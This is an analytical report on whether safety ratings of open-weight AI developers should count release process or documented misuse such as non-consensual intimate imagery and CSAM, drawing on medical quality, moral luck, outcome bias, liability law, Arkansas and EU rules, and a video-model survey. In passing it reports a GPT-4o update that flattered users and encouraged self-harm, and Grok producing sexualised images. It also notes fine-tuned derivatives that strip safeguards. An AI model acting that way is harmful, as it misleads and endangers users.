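# Rating open-weight AI developers by their release process or by the misuse of their models

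## Open-weight releases and what current ratings count

Several organisations outside the AI industry now grade AI developers on safety. They mostly look at what a developer did before releasing a model, or at how the model behaves in tests. But some developers publish their models for anyone to copy and run where the developer cannot see them. Some people use these copies to make sexual images of real persons without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII), child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or other harmful things. Raters have not settled whether this misuse should count in the developer's grade, and most current ratings have no category for it.

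### What a developer gives up

A model is essentially its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set in training and determine its output for a given input. A closed developer keeps the weights on its own servers and has customers send requests over the internet, while an open-weight developer posts the weights online. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the training data and code and attaches conditions to use.

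Those conditions bind only the people who want to comply. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 1, a language model that Meta tried to restrict to selected users in March 2023 but whose weights spread anyway. A closed developer that catches someone breaking its terms can close the account, but an open-weight developer has no such option and will probably never learn of the breach, because the user may be running the model on a home computer or on rented general-purpose servers. Some companies run well-known open models as a service and know which model each customer is using, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, though this would not cover people who run the model at home.

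A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, had shown the same fault, OpenAI could not have rolled it back for all users. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop offering a model, which prevents new downloads from those sites, but every existing copy still works.

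The British government's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose several safeguards, including monitoring, user bans and the ability to improve protections as weaknesses emerge. The paper also credits open weights with benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines, researchers can do safety work that requires the weights, and nobody can change or discontinue a model that a business depends on. That last benefit is hard to separate from the risk, because the developer also can't change or withdraw a model that someone is misusing.

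Anyone who holds the weights can also alter them, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The result is a derivative, either a new model or a small add-on file that modifies the old one. Most derivatives are made for harmless purposes, such as improving performance in a particular language, but some are made to remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose in the thousands. A separate filter that the developer ships with the model is even easier to defeat, because the user can switch it off. Derivatives circulate through distribution platforms, which are sites that host models for download. Hugging Face is the best-known general platform, and Civitai specialises in image generation. A model may pass through several people and several countries before reaching the person who misuses it.

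In August 2022, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, along with its weights. A rater could have graded the release that month on its training data, licence, safeguards and documentation. By 2026, Casper and colleagues had reported that modified open-weight diffusion models, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs, had become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. The facts about the original release had not changed. Lowering the grade now would hold the company answerable for what strangers did with copies, but keeping it the same would leave out of the rating the harm most readers would want to know about. To lower it fairly, a rater would also need to know how many of the cases involved Stable Diffusion and how many would have happened without it. A finding about the whole family of models doesn't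 provide that information.

### Three kinds of evidence

A rater might look at a developer's release process, test results or documented misuse. The release process is everything the developer did before and at release, including its testing, licence terms and documentation. Suppose a developer releases an image model, and a rater is worried about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). If the developer removed explicit pictures from the training data, that is evidence about the release process. If a laboratory then sends the model a hundred requests for sexual images of named people and the model refuses ninety-five, that is a test result. If a court convicts a man a year later of using a derivative of the model to make such images of a colleague, that is documented misuse, meaning harmful use that a named source has recorded.

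A developer can do well or badly on any combination of release process, laboratory tests and recorded misuse. A careful developer's model may fail a laboratory test, and a model that passes may still appear in court records because a user altered it first. A model with no recorded misuse may be safe, little used, or widely misused by people who haven't been caught.

Medicine has long sorted its evidence in a similar way. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted in 2005), by the physician Avedis Donabedian, distinguished three things that an assessor of care might examine. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and hospital administration. Process is what the doctors do, judged by whether they applied what medicine currently knows to be good care. Outcome is whether the patient recovered, regained function or survived. Donabedian advised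 caution in using outcomes because many things other than care affect recovery, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a high death rate can show that something is wrong but not what. He still concluded that outcomes are, by and large, "the ultimate validators" of quality.

Release process corresponds fairly well to Donabedian's process, and documented misuse to outcome. Past that the fit is loose, and it's worth seeing where.

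None of the three kinds of evidence above corresponds to structure, which consists of facts about the company rather than about any particular release, such as a policy that protects whistleblowers or a board with the power to stop a launch. Current ratings count a good deal of structure. Donabedian warned that nobody had properly established the link from structure to process or outcome.

Test results, such as benchmark scores, are not outcomes in Donabedian's scheme, even though they are numbers that describe what the model does rather than what the company promised. Donabedian separated the care doctors give from their capacity to give it, and put hypothetical test situations under capacity. He put "procedural end points", intermediate results that are means to something further, under process. A refusal rate fits either description, because it records what the model did in a laboratory,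 where nobody was harmed or spared by the result. This classification matters for the largest of the current ratings.

"Outcome" has a narrower meaning in medicine. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a later paper on quality in epidemiology, gives Donabedian's definition as changes "in individuals and populations that can be attributed to health care". A record of misuse lacks that attribution, since the police may have the images without knowing which model produced them. Donabedian's scheme also doesn't account for the person who misuses the model. A doctor treats the patient whose survival the assessor counts, but a developer never meets the victim of an abusive image, whom someone else chose to harm.

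### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The Index has a broader scope than any comparable rating. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (six indicators), Current Harms (nine), Safety Frameworks (four), Existential Safety (four), Governance and Accountability (four), and Information Sharing (ten). Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Five companies returned it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all publish weights, did not.

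Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decided which mattered most. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. A change of one letter grade in a company's Current Harms score therefore moves its overall score by about 0.17, which is more than the 0.14 between DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) at the bottom of the table.

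In the Current Harms domain, where one would expect to find misuse, seven of the nine indicators measure process or capacity by Donabedian's sorting. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless describes the domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of the seven are benchmarks or collections of benchmarks, including AIR-Bench, which measures the share of 5,694 harmful requests that a model appropriately refuses. The other three check safeguards: whether fine-tuning can remove a model's protections, whether the company watermarks AI-generated content, and how it treats users' data. The remaining two indicators in the domain, both new in this edition, deal with military use and major safety incidents.

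The institute acknowledges the gap. It quotes one of its own reviewers, who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and says that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the harm. It asks readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. One reason it gives for the narrow scope is that many real-world harms are hard to quantify or attribute.

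Five of the nine companies matter most here because they publish the weights of at least some major models. The table gives their Current Harms grades and two of the benchmark results available to the experts. Both benchmarks are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer.

| Developer | Flagship tested | Weights of flagship | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
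| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | No score | No score | D- |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | Open | 0.81 | 0.94 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max Preview | Closed | 0.98 | 0.86 | C- |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Open | 0.80 | 0.78 | D- |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Open | 0.67 | 0.40 | F |

The Index tests each company's flagship model, and Meta and Alibaba keep theirs closed. Its benchmark scores therefore don't cover Meta's Llama family or Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, which are the ones people can download. Meta has no benchmark scores, so its D- must rest on other evidence; one reviewer cited its record on children's safety. Alibaba's flagship scored higher on HELM Safety than any other company's model, but Alibaba earned only a C-.

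The Future of Life Institute considers open weights directly in two of the domain's indicators, with opposite effects. The fine-tuning indicator records which companies have released weights and whether those weights have tamper-resistant safeguards. None of the five companies' released weights do, so the indicator can do little more than separate companies that released a flagship model from those that released a weaker one. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, no company can fully meet this standard. The privacy indicator counts the availability of weights in a company's favour, because users can then run the model without sending their data to anyone. Both judgments are reasonable, but neither depends on what anyone has done with the weights.

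The remaining indicator, incidents, covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm involving a company's AI products and evaluates the company's response. It can clearly affect a grade. Google DeepMind and xAI have identical scores on HELM Safety (0.87), AIR-Bench (0.77) and TrustLLM (0.57), and xAI does better on the fourth set, but Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. The reviewers' criticism of xAI centred on the sexualised images, some of them of children, that its Grok system had produced in bulk. The two companies also differ in watermarking and other ways, so the images may not explain the whole gap, but they very likely explain much of it.

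Grok, though, is a service that xAI runs. The indicator's definition does not exclude the misuse of downloaded weights, but none of the entries for the five companies in the table concerns it. They cover matters such as data leaks, cyberattacks and the companies' own chatbots. The definition also fits such misuse poorly, because it is not obvious that a stranger's derivative is still the company's product, and a company that cannot withdraw a model has few ways to respond well. Outsiders cannot work out how much the indicator counts. It would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall score, a little under 2 percent, if an expert weighted all nine indicators equally, but the experts could choose other weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

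### Other current ratings

The other ratings each have a narrower object, and in each case the object leaves little or no room for misuse of downloaded weights.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they would manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. To assess what the frameworks commit each company to do, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. This method can identify vague promises, but it is less useful for most of the developers in the table above, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no framework of their own.

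*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates companies on disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was 41. As a group, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain, but the best-known of them did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba got 26, and Meta also finished in the bottom half. The index is more relevant to this report than SaferAI's because one of its domains covers what companies disclose about how people use their models and how they measure the effects after release. But a company earns those points by publishing the information, regardless of what it shows. Donabedian had a similar worry about hospitals, where assessors who worked from patients' charts could not always tell whether they were rating the care or the record of it. The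 problem is worse for open weights because the developer often has no usage data to disclose.

Two trackers from December 2026 base their ratings on test results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some of its numbers come from human testers rather than scripts. In a November 2026 competition, about 4,500 participants made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, and 2.8 percent succeeded. Participants were invited to attack the models, so a successful attempt is a finding about the model rather than a case of misuse.

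Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines five evaluations. The score balances how often a model refuses harmful requests against how often it answers harmless ones, so that a model cannot come top by refusing everything, but refusal carries more weight. The testers reach closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer runs there. They sensibly run open-weight models on local machines without separate safety classifiers, as a determined misuser would. The score applies only to the model tested, so a derivative trained to stop refusing would need its own. The index covers child safety from the start, but the risk list published with it marks non-consensual sexual imagery as "future scope".

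## Choosing whether to judge conduct, results or both

Most current raters leave the misuse of downloaded weights out of their grades. There are decent arguments both for doing so and for thinking that a safety rating without it misses the point. Lawyers and managers have long debated whether to judge people by their conduct or by its results, and a fair amount of what they and others have learned applies to AI developers.

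### The case for judging the release process

A developer decides which pictures to train on, how long to test and what to put in the licence, but not who downloads the model. A grade for the release process therefore covers only things the developer could have done differently. A rater can also publish this grade on release day, when many users are choosing a model, whereas a record of misuse takes months or years to build up.

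The gravest harms give a stronger reason to judge conduct. Suppose a rater worries that an open model could help someone make a biological weapon. Until that happens, a developer that skipped its tests has the same clean record as one that tested for six months. A low grade afterward would come too late to prevent the harm.

The best reply is that scoring developers on their process requires knowing which precautions work. If filtering the training data does little to reduce abuse, a developer doesn't deserve full marks for doing it, and we need evidence, not a checklist, to find out whether safeguards reduce misuse. I don't think this reply answers the weapons case, though.

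 Where no record exists, an unproven precaution is all a rater has to go on.

### The case for judging results

People whose grade depends on paperwork will produce paperwork. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how American intelligence agencies take the blame for failing to predict events that may have been unpredictable. They argue that these blame games reward "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". An AI company can likewise publish a long safety document that nobody there acts on. (The example cuts both ways, since blame for bad results is what produced the symbolism.)

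Results also show whether safeguards held after release. A high refusal rate means little if a derivative that refuses nothing appeared within a week and everyone who wanted abusive images used that instead. A record of misuse can also include harms that nobody thought to put on a checklist. For example, a rater who tested only the model as released would have learned nothing about what people could do with small add-on files.

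Against this, the number of recorded cases rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the developer's care. Popularity is the most obvious one.

### Two equally careful developers

Philosophers call this difficulty moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the term at a symposium in 1976, and Thomas Nagel replied with a paper of the same title. Nagel began with a principle that most people intuitively accept, that we shouldn't judge people for what they couldn't control, and then pointed out how often we break it. If a driver neglects his brakes and hits a child who runs into the road, we blame him far more than an equally negligent driver who hit no one. Nagel did not think we could fix this by applying the principle strictly, because our characters and circumstances are also largely beyond our control, and we would be left with almost nothing to judge people for.

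Suppose two developers release image models in the same month, with the same filtering, tests and licence. A volunteer writes a convenient interface for one of the models, and that model becomes popular. Two years later, investigators have tied 400 cases of NCII to the popular model and four to the other. A rater who counts cases will give the popular model's developer the worse grade, although nothing that developer did explains the difference, while a rater who follows Nagel's principle has to grade the two equally.

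Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander won't, and we would think less of a driver who shrugged it off. Similarly, even if the first developer was blameless at release, it would be odd for it to treat the 400 cases as none of its business. A rater can fairly grade what the developer did on learning of them, such as asking hosting sites to remove abusive derivatives or changing its next model.

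The example simplifies real life in two ways. First, popularity isn't purely luck. A developer that promotes its model to millions of people knows that more of them will misuse it, and can take more care. Second, a rater never knows that two developers took the same care, so misuse can be evidence about the process. If one model turns up in a hundred times as many cases, it may just be more popular, but its developer may also have filtered the data less thoroughly than its report suggested.

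### How knowing the outcome affects a judge

People tend to infer too much about the quality of a decision from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments to test whether people judge a decision by its result even when the result gives them no new information.

In Baron and Hershey's first study, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the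 students whether they ought to take outcomes into account, seven said no, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

The later experiments ruled out other explanations. One used money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so participants could not suppose that the decision maker had extra information, and the gap was 9.9 points on a 60-point scale. In another, participants predicted a physician's future competence after being told that someone else performed the operation, and the bias still appeared.

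In the fifth, 111 students said how willing they were to let a fellow student choose between decks of cards for them. In one version, the fellow student drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a loss, which suggests that the unknown deck is bad, than after a win. Yet among those who read that the student had won, 13 became more willing to let the student choose and one became less willing. Among those who read that the student had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

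In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the first experiment with 692 online participants and found the effect again.

The finding matters for ratings that rely on expert panels, such as the *AI Safety Index*. In the experiments that asked people to rate decisions, the bias was about 5 to 17 percent of the scale. If experts behaved like these students, a company's grade would shift by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is a crude conversion, and experts may do better. But believing that outcomes are irrelevant won't protect them, since most of the students believed that too. A panel could grade the release process before it sees any record of misuse, or have different people assess the process and the misuse. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing it from the point of view of the person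 who made it.

Panels sometimes have good reason to look at misuse. Unlike the students, who knew everything relevant that the physician knew, raters don't know everything a developer knew. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence in such cases, especially when decision makers have reason to deceive their evaluators. They also accept that an outcome can improve later decisions of the same kind. A developer that has seen people misuse its first image model knows more when it releases the second, and a rater can judge the second release in light of that knowledge.

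### How grading affects the people graded

A rating is also meant to change what developers do, and the evidence on this conflicts. In a 1996 laboratory study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared people who had to justify how they reached their judgments with people who answered only for the results, and found that justifying the method helped. They likened accountability for results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice on how to do it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite the study as one in which accountability improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen.

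A much larger experiment pointed the other way. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 inside a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored, with 1,850 participants and up to 137 questions about world events. Everyone in the main comparison had the same training. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three regimes:

- Process: a score based half on habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating, and half on how other forecasters rated their written reasoning.
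- Outcome: a score for accuracy alone.
- Hybrid: both scores, with equal weight.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually, and the hybrid group then did about as well as the outcome group. People who reported using the recommended methods forecast better in every group, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, came last. Its explanations were the most persuasive, with readers changing their own forecasts after 10.6 percent of viewings, compared with 8.2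 percent for the outcome group's explanations.

An AI developer has less chance to learn from results than these forecasters had. The forecasters got a clear answer on some question about three times a month, while a developer releases only a few models a year and hears about misuse late and in fragments. Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), reports that accountability generally failed to improve judgment on tasks that were highly random or politically charged, and sometimes made it worse. The misuse of open models is arguably both. So the tournament gives some support to rating developers partly on results, but only if the results come quickly and are measured well.

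Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two errors that people make when conditions keep changing: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. A developer could make either error. It might keep improving a safeguard because the checklist still gives points for it, even though users learned to remove it last year, or it might drop a useful safeguard because no harm happened to be recorded.

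Raters' preferences may be an unreliable guide to this choice. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) found that conservative managers preferred outcome accountability and liberal managers preferred process accountability when no policy area was specified, but that these preferences reversed for affirmative action. A rater's opinion of open weights may well have a similar influence.

### Liability and regulation

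The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with setting safety rules in advance. A rating that counts misuse resembles liability, and one that checks the release process resembles regulation, although a bad grade hurts a company's reputation rather than making it pay damages. Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

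Liability works better than regulation when the company knows more than the regulator about the risks and the cost of reducing them, because the company can then choose its own precautions. An open-weight developer knows more about its training data and what filtering would cost. After release, it largely loses this advantage because it can't see how people use the model, and a child-protection hotline may well know more.

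The threat of liability weakens when the harm could exceed everything the developer owns. Meta could pay for a great deal of harm, but a start-up with a dozen employees or a hobbyist who uploads a derivative model could not. Ratings have the same weakness, because a low grade doesn't hurt an anonymous uploader with no reputation to lose or a company that has closed.

Liability also fails when those who cause harm seldom face a claim, perhaps because the harm is spread over many victims, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. Of the reasons liability fails, this one applies most to open-weight models. The victim of an abusive image usually can't tell which model produced it. A rating based on recorded misuse would miss most of the misuse that victims couldn't trace.

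Administrative cost generally favours liability over regulation, because courts spend money only when someone brings a claim, while a regulator has to check the careful as well as the careless. With open weights, the comparison depends on who is being rated. A handful of companies release the major models, and checking each release costs little compared with tracing thousands of images. Nobody could check every derivative in advance, so for those it makes more sense to wait for signs of trouble.

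On balance, Shavell's conditions favour judging the original developer by its release process, mainly because so much misuse can't be traced. But Shavell thought rules and liability could be used together. If following the rules protected a company from all liability, no company would do more than the rules required, and rules written with imperfect knowledge will require too little of some companies. A rating that guarantees an A for completing a checklist has the same problem.

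### Counting misuse that was foreseeable and reducible

A middle position is to count misuse against a developer only if the developer could have foreseen it at release and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. This is close to the ordinary legal idea of negligence, which the American judge Learned Hand put as a formula in 1947: a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm times its size. For a model that may cause many separate harms, one can write the test as

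$$B < (n_0 - n_1)\,h$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of cases a sensible person would expect without it and with it, and $h$ is the harm in a typical case.

Suppose filtering the training data would have cut the expected cases of misuse from 1,000 to 800. A developer that skipped the filter is answerable for 200 cases if filtering would have cost less than the harm from those cases. It isn't answerable for the other 800, even though they are also real misuse of its model. This calculation doesn't use the number of cases that actually occur. If 5,000 occur, that is a reason to ask whether the developer's estimate was honest, but it doesn't prove the estimate was dishonest.

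Much depends on whether keeping the weights private counts as a precaution. If it does, most of the misuse that the release added was reducible, and $B$ becomes everything that users and researchers would have lost without open weights. If it doesn't, the developer is responsible only for how it released the model. People who disagree about open weights will tend to disagree about this too, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

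Misuse easily seems foreseeable once it has happened. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how a situation had turned out overestimated the probability that others, who didn't know, would have given to that result. A panel that reads about a strange new kind of abuse will likewise feel that the developer should have seen it coming. Raters could guard against this by publishing a dated list of the misuses they consider foreseeable and judging each release by the list in force on its release date. The list would grow over time. Sexual misuse was probably foreseeable for an image model in August 2022, but the developer of one released in 2026 has four years of evidence about how it happens, so the same precautions deserve a lower grade.

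### Arkansas Act 827

Legislators have already written versions of this standard. The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (Act 827, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a realistic fake sexual image of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also allows two kinds of civil claim against the provider or developer of the technology used.

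The state's Attorney General can sue if a prompt-based image generator substantially or entirely produced the unlawful image and the provider or developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". This test requires both harm and a failure of process. An injured person can also sue the provider or developer, under wording that doesn't mention safeguards. Read literally, that wording would let a victim recover from a developer that had taken every sensible precaution, though a court might still require some fault.

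The Act does not exempt a developer that only publishes weights. Such a developer is still a "developer of image generation technology", even if it charged nothing and never handled the request. The exemption for telecommunication and information services that carry other people's content applies only to the criminal offence.

The Act leaves two gaps that matter a good deal for such a developer. It doesn't specify who counts as the developer of the technology "used" when the user ran a third party's derivative of the model, or when safeguards have to be in place. If they are required at release, a developer can comply by filtering its data and training the model to refuse. If they must still be in place when someone generates the image, hardly any open-weight developer could be sure of complying, because users can remove them.

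The phrase "reasonable safeguards" is also undefined, though bills in other states suggest what it might cover. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, on sexual material harmful to minors, lists reporting tools, output filters and the removal of explicit images from training data. Only the effect of the last remains in the weights after download. A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature offers a safe harbour to image-generation services that adopt reasonable safeguards, whereas Arkansas offers no safe harbour to anyone in a private claim.

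### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union, by contrast, bans AI systems that create non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

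The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act of 2024, prohibits placing a system on the market if making such material is its intended purpose. It also prohibits doing so if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. Both prohibitions apply even if no one has been harmed. A record of misuse can still matter because it may show that the outcome was foreseeable and may trigger the duty to correct.

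The first question for a developer that publishes only weights is whether the ban covers it. Giving the model away doesn't exempt the developer. Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, anyone who develops a system and places it on the market is a provider, "whether for payment or free of charge", and the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. But the ban concerns AI *systems*, which the Act treats separately from models. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the 2024 text, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that posts only a file of weights can therefore argue that it has placed no system on the market, and that the provider is whoever builds the file into an app. This argument is weaker if the developer also supplies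 software to run the model or an online demonstration.

A recital in the new regulation says that corrective measures must be reasonable in light of how the provider distributes the system, "such as open-source releases". So the law probably doesn't require a developer to recall copies it can't reach. It might require the developer to release a safer version or ask hosting sites to take down an abusive derivative, but the text doesn't specify either.

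If the ban does apply, many cases will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". The ban clearly covers a model that produces the prohibited images from a plain request, and probably doesn't cover one that does so only after extensive further training. A model that needs a ready-made add-on file falls somewhere between, because making the file takes skill but loading it takes very little. Switching off a separate filter hardly seems significant, and the recital requires providers to allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. Open-weight developers therefore have a reason to prefer data cleaning and refusal training, which the recital lists among possible measures, to filters that a user can delete.

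Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decision-making, argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for misuse by others. The final wording comes close to this position because it requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. The Commission's guidelines may add detail, and a consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework.

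The ban prohibits use only by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional activity. A man who runs a downloaded model at home to make sexual images of a colleague may be committing a crime under national law, but he isn't breaching this ban.

| Legal route | Requires an actual unlawful image | Requires missing safeguards | Refers to open releases |
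|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, claim by the Attorney General | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arkansas, claim by an injured person | Yes | Not in the wording | No |
| EU ban, system intended for such material | No | No | No |
| EU ban, other systems | No | Yes | In a recital |

### What the rating is for

A company choosing a model for customer service mostly wants to know how the model will behave when the company uses it. It can learn that from the release process and test results, but very little of it from a stranger's abuse of a derivative. A hosting site deciding whether to carry the model wants to know how much abuse to expect, so it would want the misuse record even if the developer had been blameless.

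A rater who hopes to improve future releases should mostly grade what a developer can still change before the next one. Records of misuse can help correct the checklist. If a particular safeguard keeps failing in derivatives, the rater can stop giving points for it and ask for something better. A developer that ignores what happened to its last model should lose marks for the next. The tournament result is a reason to also give recorded misuse some direct weight where the record is good enough, though how to combine the two scores is a separate problem.

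Blame requires the most demanding standard. Before blaming a developer for a case of misuse, a rater should be able to show that the developer's model was involved, that the misuse was foreseeable at release, and that a practical precaution would have made it less likely. Two developers who skipped the same precaution deserve the same blame for skipping it, even if only one had a popular model.

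## Checking whether the release process predicts misuse

A process score is useful only if developers who score higher see less misuse of their models. Hospital assessors who check whether patients got the right drug can usually cite trials showing that the drug works. Raters of AI developers have no comparable evidence for most items on their checklists. The evidence on sexual misuse consists of one survey of video models, some counts for a single family of image models and a few laboratory experiments.

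### Steps taken and steps only reported

Casper and colleagues list five kinds of technical precaution that make sense for open weights because users can't simply switch them off: filtering the training data, training the model to resist tampering or to lose harmful abilities, testing it after deliberate tampering, releasing it in stages, and making its copies traceable. For an image or video model, a rater would also consider the licence terms and the documentation.

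A rater learns about most of these steps from the developer, who may exaggerate some and leave out others. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found a single sentence on explicit content in Alibaba's technical report for its video model Wan 2.1. Alibaba wrote that it had scored all its training data for such content and filtered it accordingly. Outsiders can't tell from this how much of the explicit material the filter removed. The model card (the information sheet that comes with a model) for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Microsoft reproduces on its Azure service, gives the detector and the cut-off score. The images came from a public collection, LAION-5B, so an outsider could run the same detector and see what it missed. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered, so even specialists can't compare one filter with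 another.

| Step | Evidence that the developer took it |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The detector and cut-off, the share of explicit material left, and data that outsiders can sample |
| Suppressing harmful abilities after training | Outside tests of the released weights |
| Testing for misuse | A published method and results, including results after further training |
| Staged release | Dates of the earlier, limited release and what the developer changed because of it |
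| Licence terms | The licence itself |

A developer can also take a step that does nothing to prevent misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and a filter for explicit images, so a rater with a simple checklist would have given it four ticks. But users could ignore the terms and switch off the filter, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that the beta test reportedly did not check for NCII.

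A rater can't ask a developer for results from tests of whether a model can generate CSAM, because trying to generate it is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, whatever the reason. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial substitute that examines a model's internal responses without producing a picture. In trials, the method reliably identified add-on files trained on CSAM or adult pornography. A hosting site could use it to screen uploads, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could misuse the original model.

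### Ten families of video models

Kamachee and colleagues published their survey in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They began with the general-purpose video generators on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. These belonged to ten families, where a family is all the versions and derivatives of one developer's named model.

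They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups and found only a few where they could count how people used each family. They chose six Reddit forums (three for ordinary AI images and video and three for sexually explicit material), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models. On Reddit, they searched all six forums for each model's name. On Civitai and the archive, they searched for models twice, first with the site's explicit-content filter off and then with it on, and counted the difference as explicit. They also counted the videos on Civitai made with each model.

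A popular model gets more hits of every kind, so Kamachee and colleagues compared shares instead of totals. Writing NSFW ("not safe for work") for explicit content and SFW for the rest, the ratio for each model is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{model's share of all NSFW hits}}{\text{model's share of all SFW hits}}$$

Wan 2.x had 40.08 percent of the NSFW hits on Reddit and 15.79 percent of the SFW hits, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a model appears in explicit material more than its general popularity would suggest.

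Finally, they searched the developers' technical reports and licences for safeguards against NCII and wrote to all ten developers. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, and their reply was brief.

| Model family | Reddit ratio | Civitai and archive, models | Civitai, videos | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
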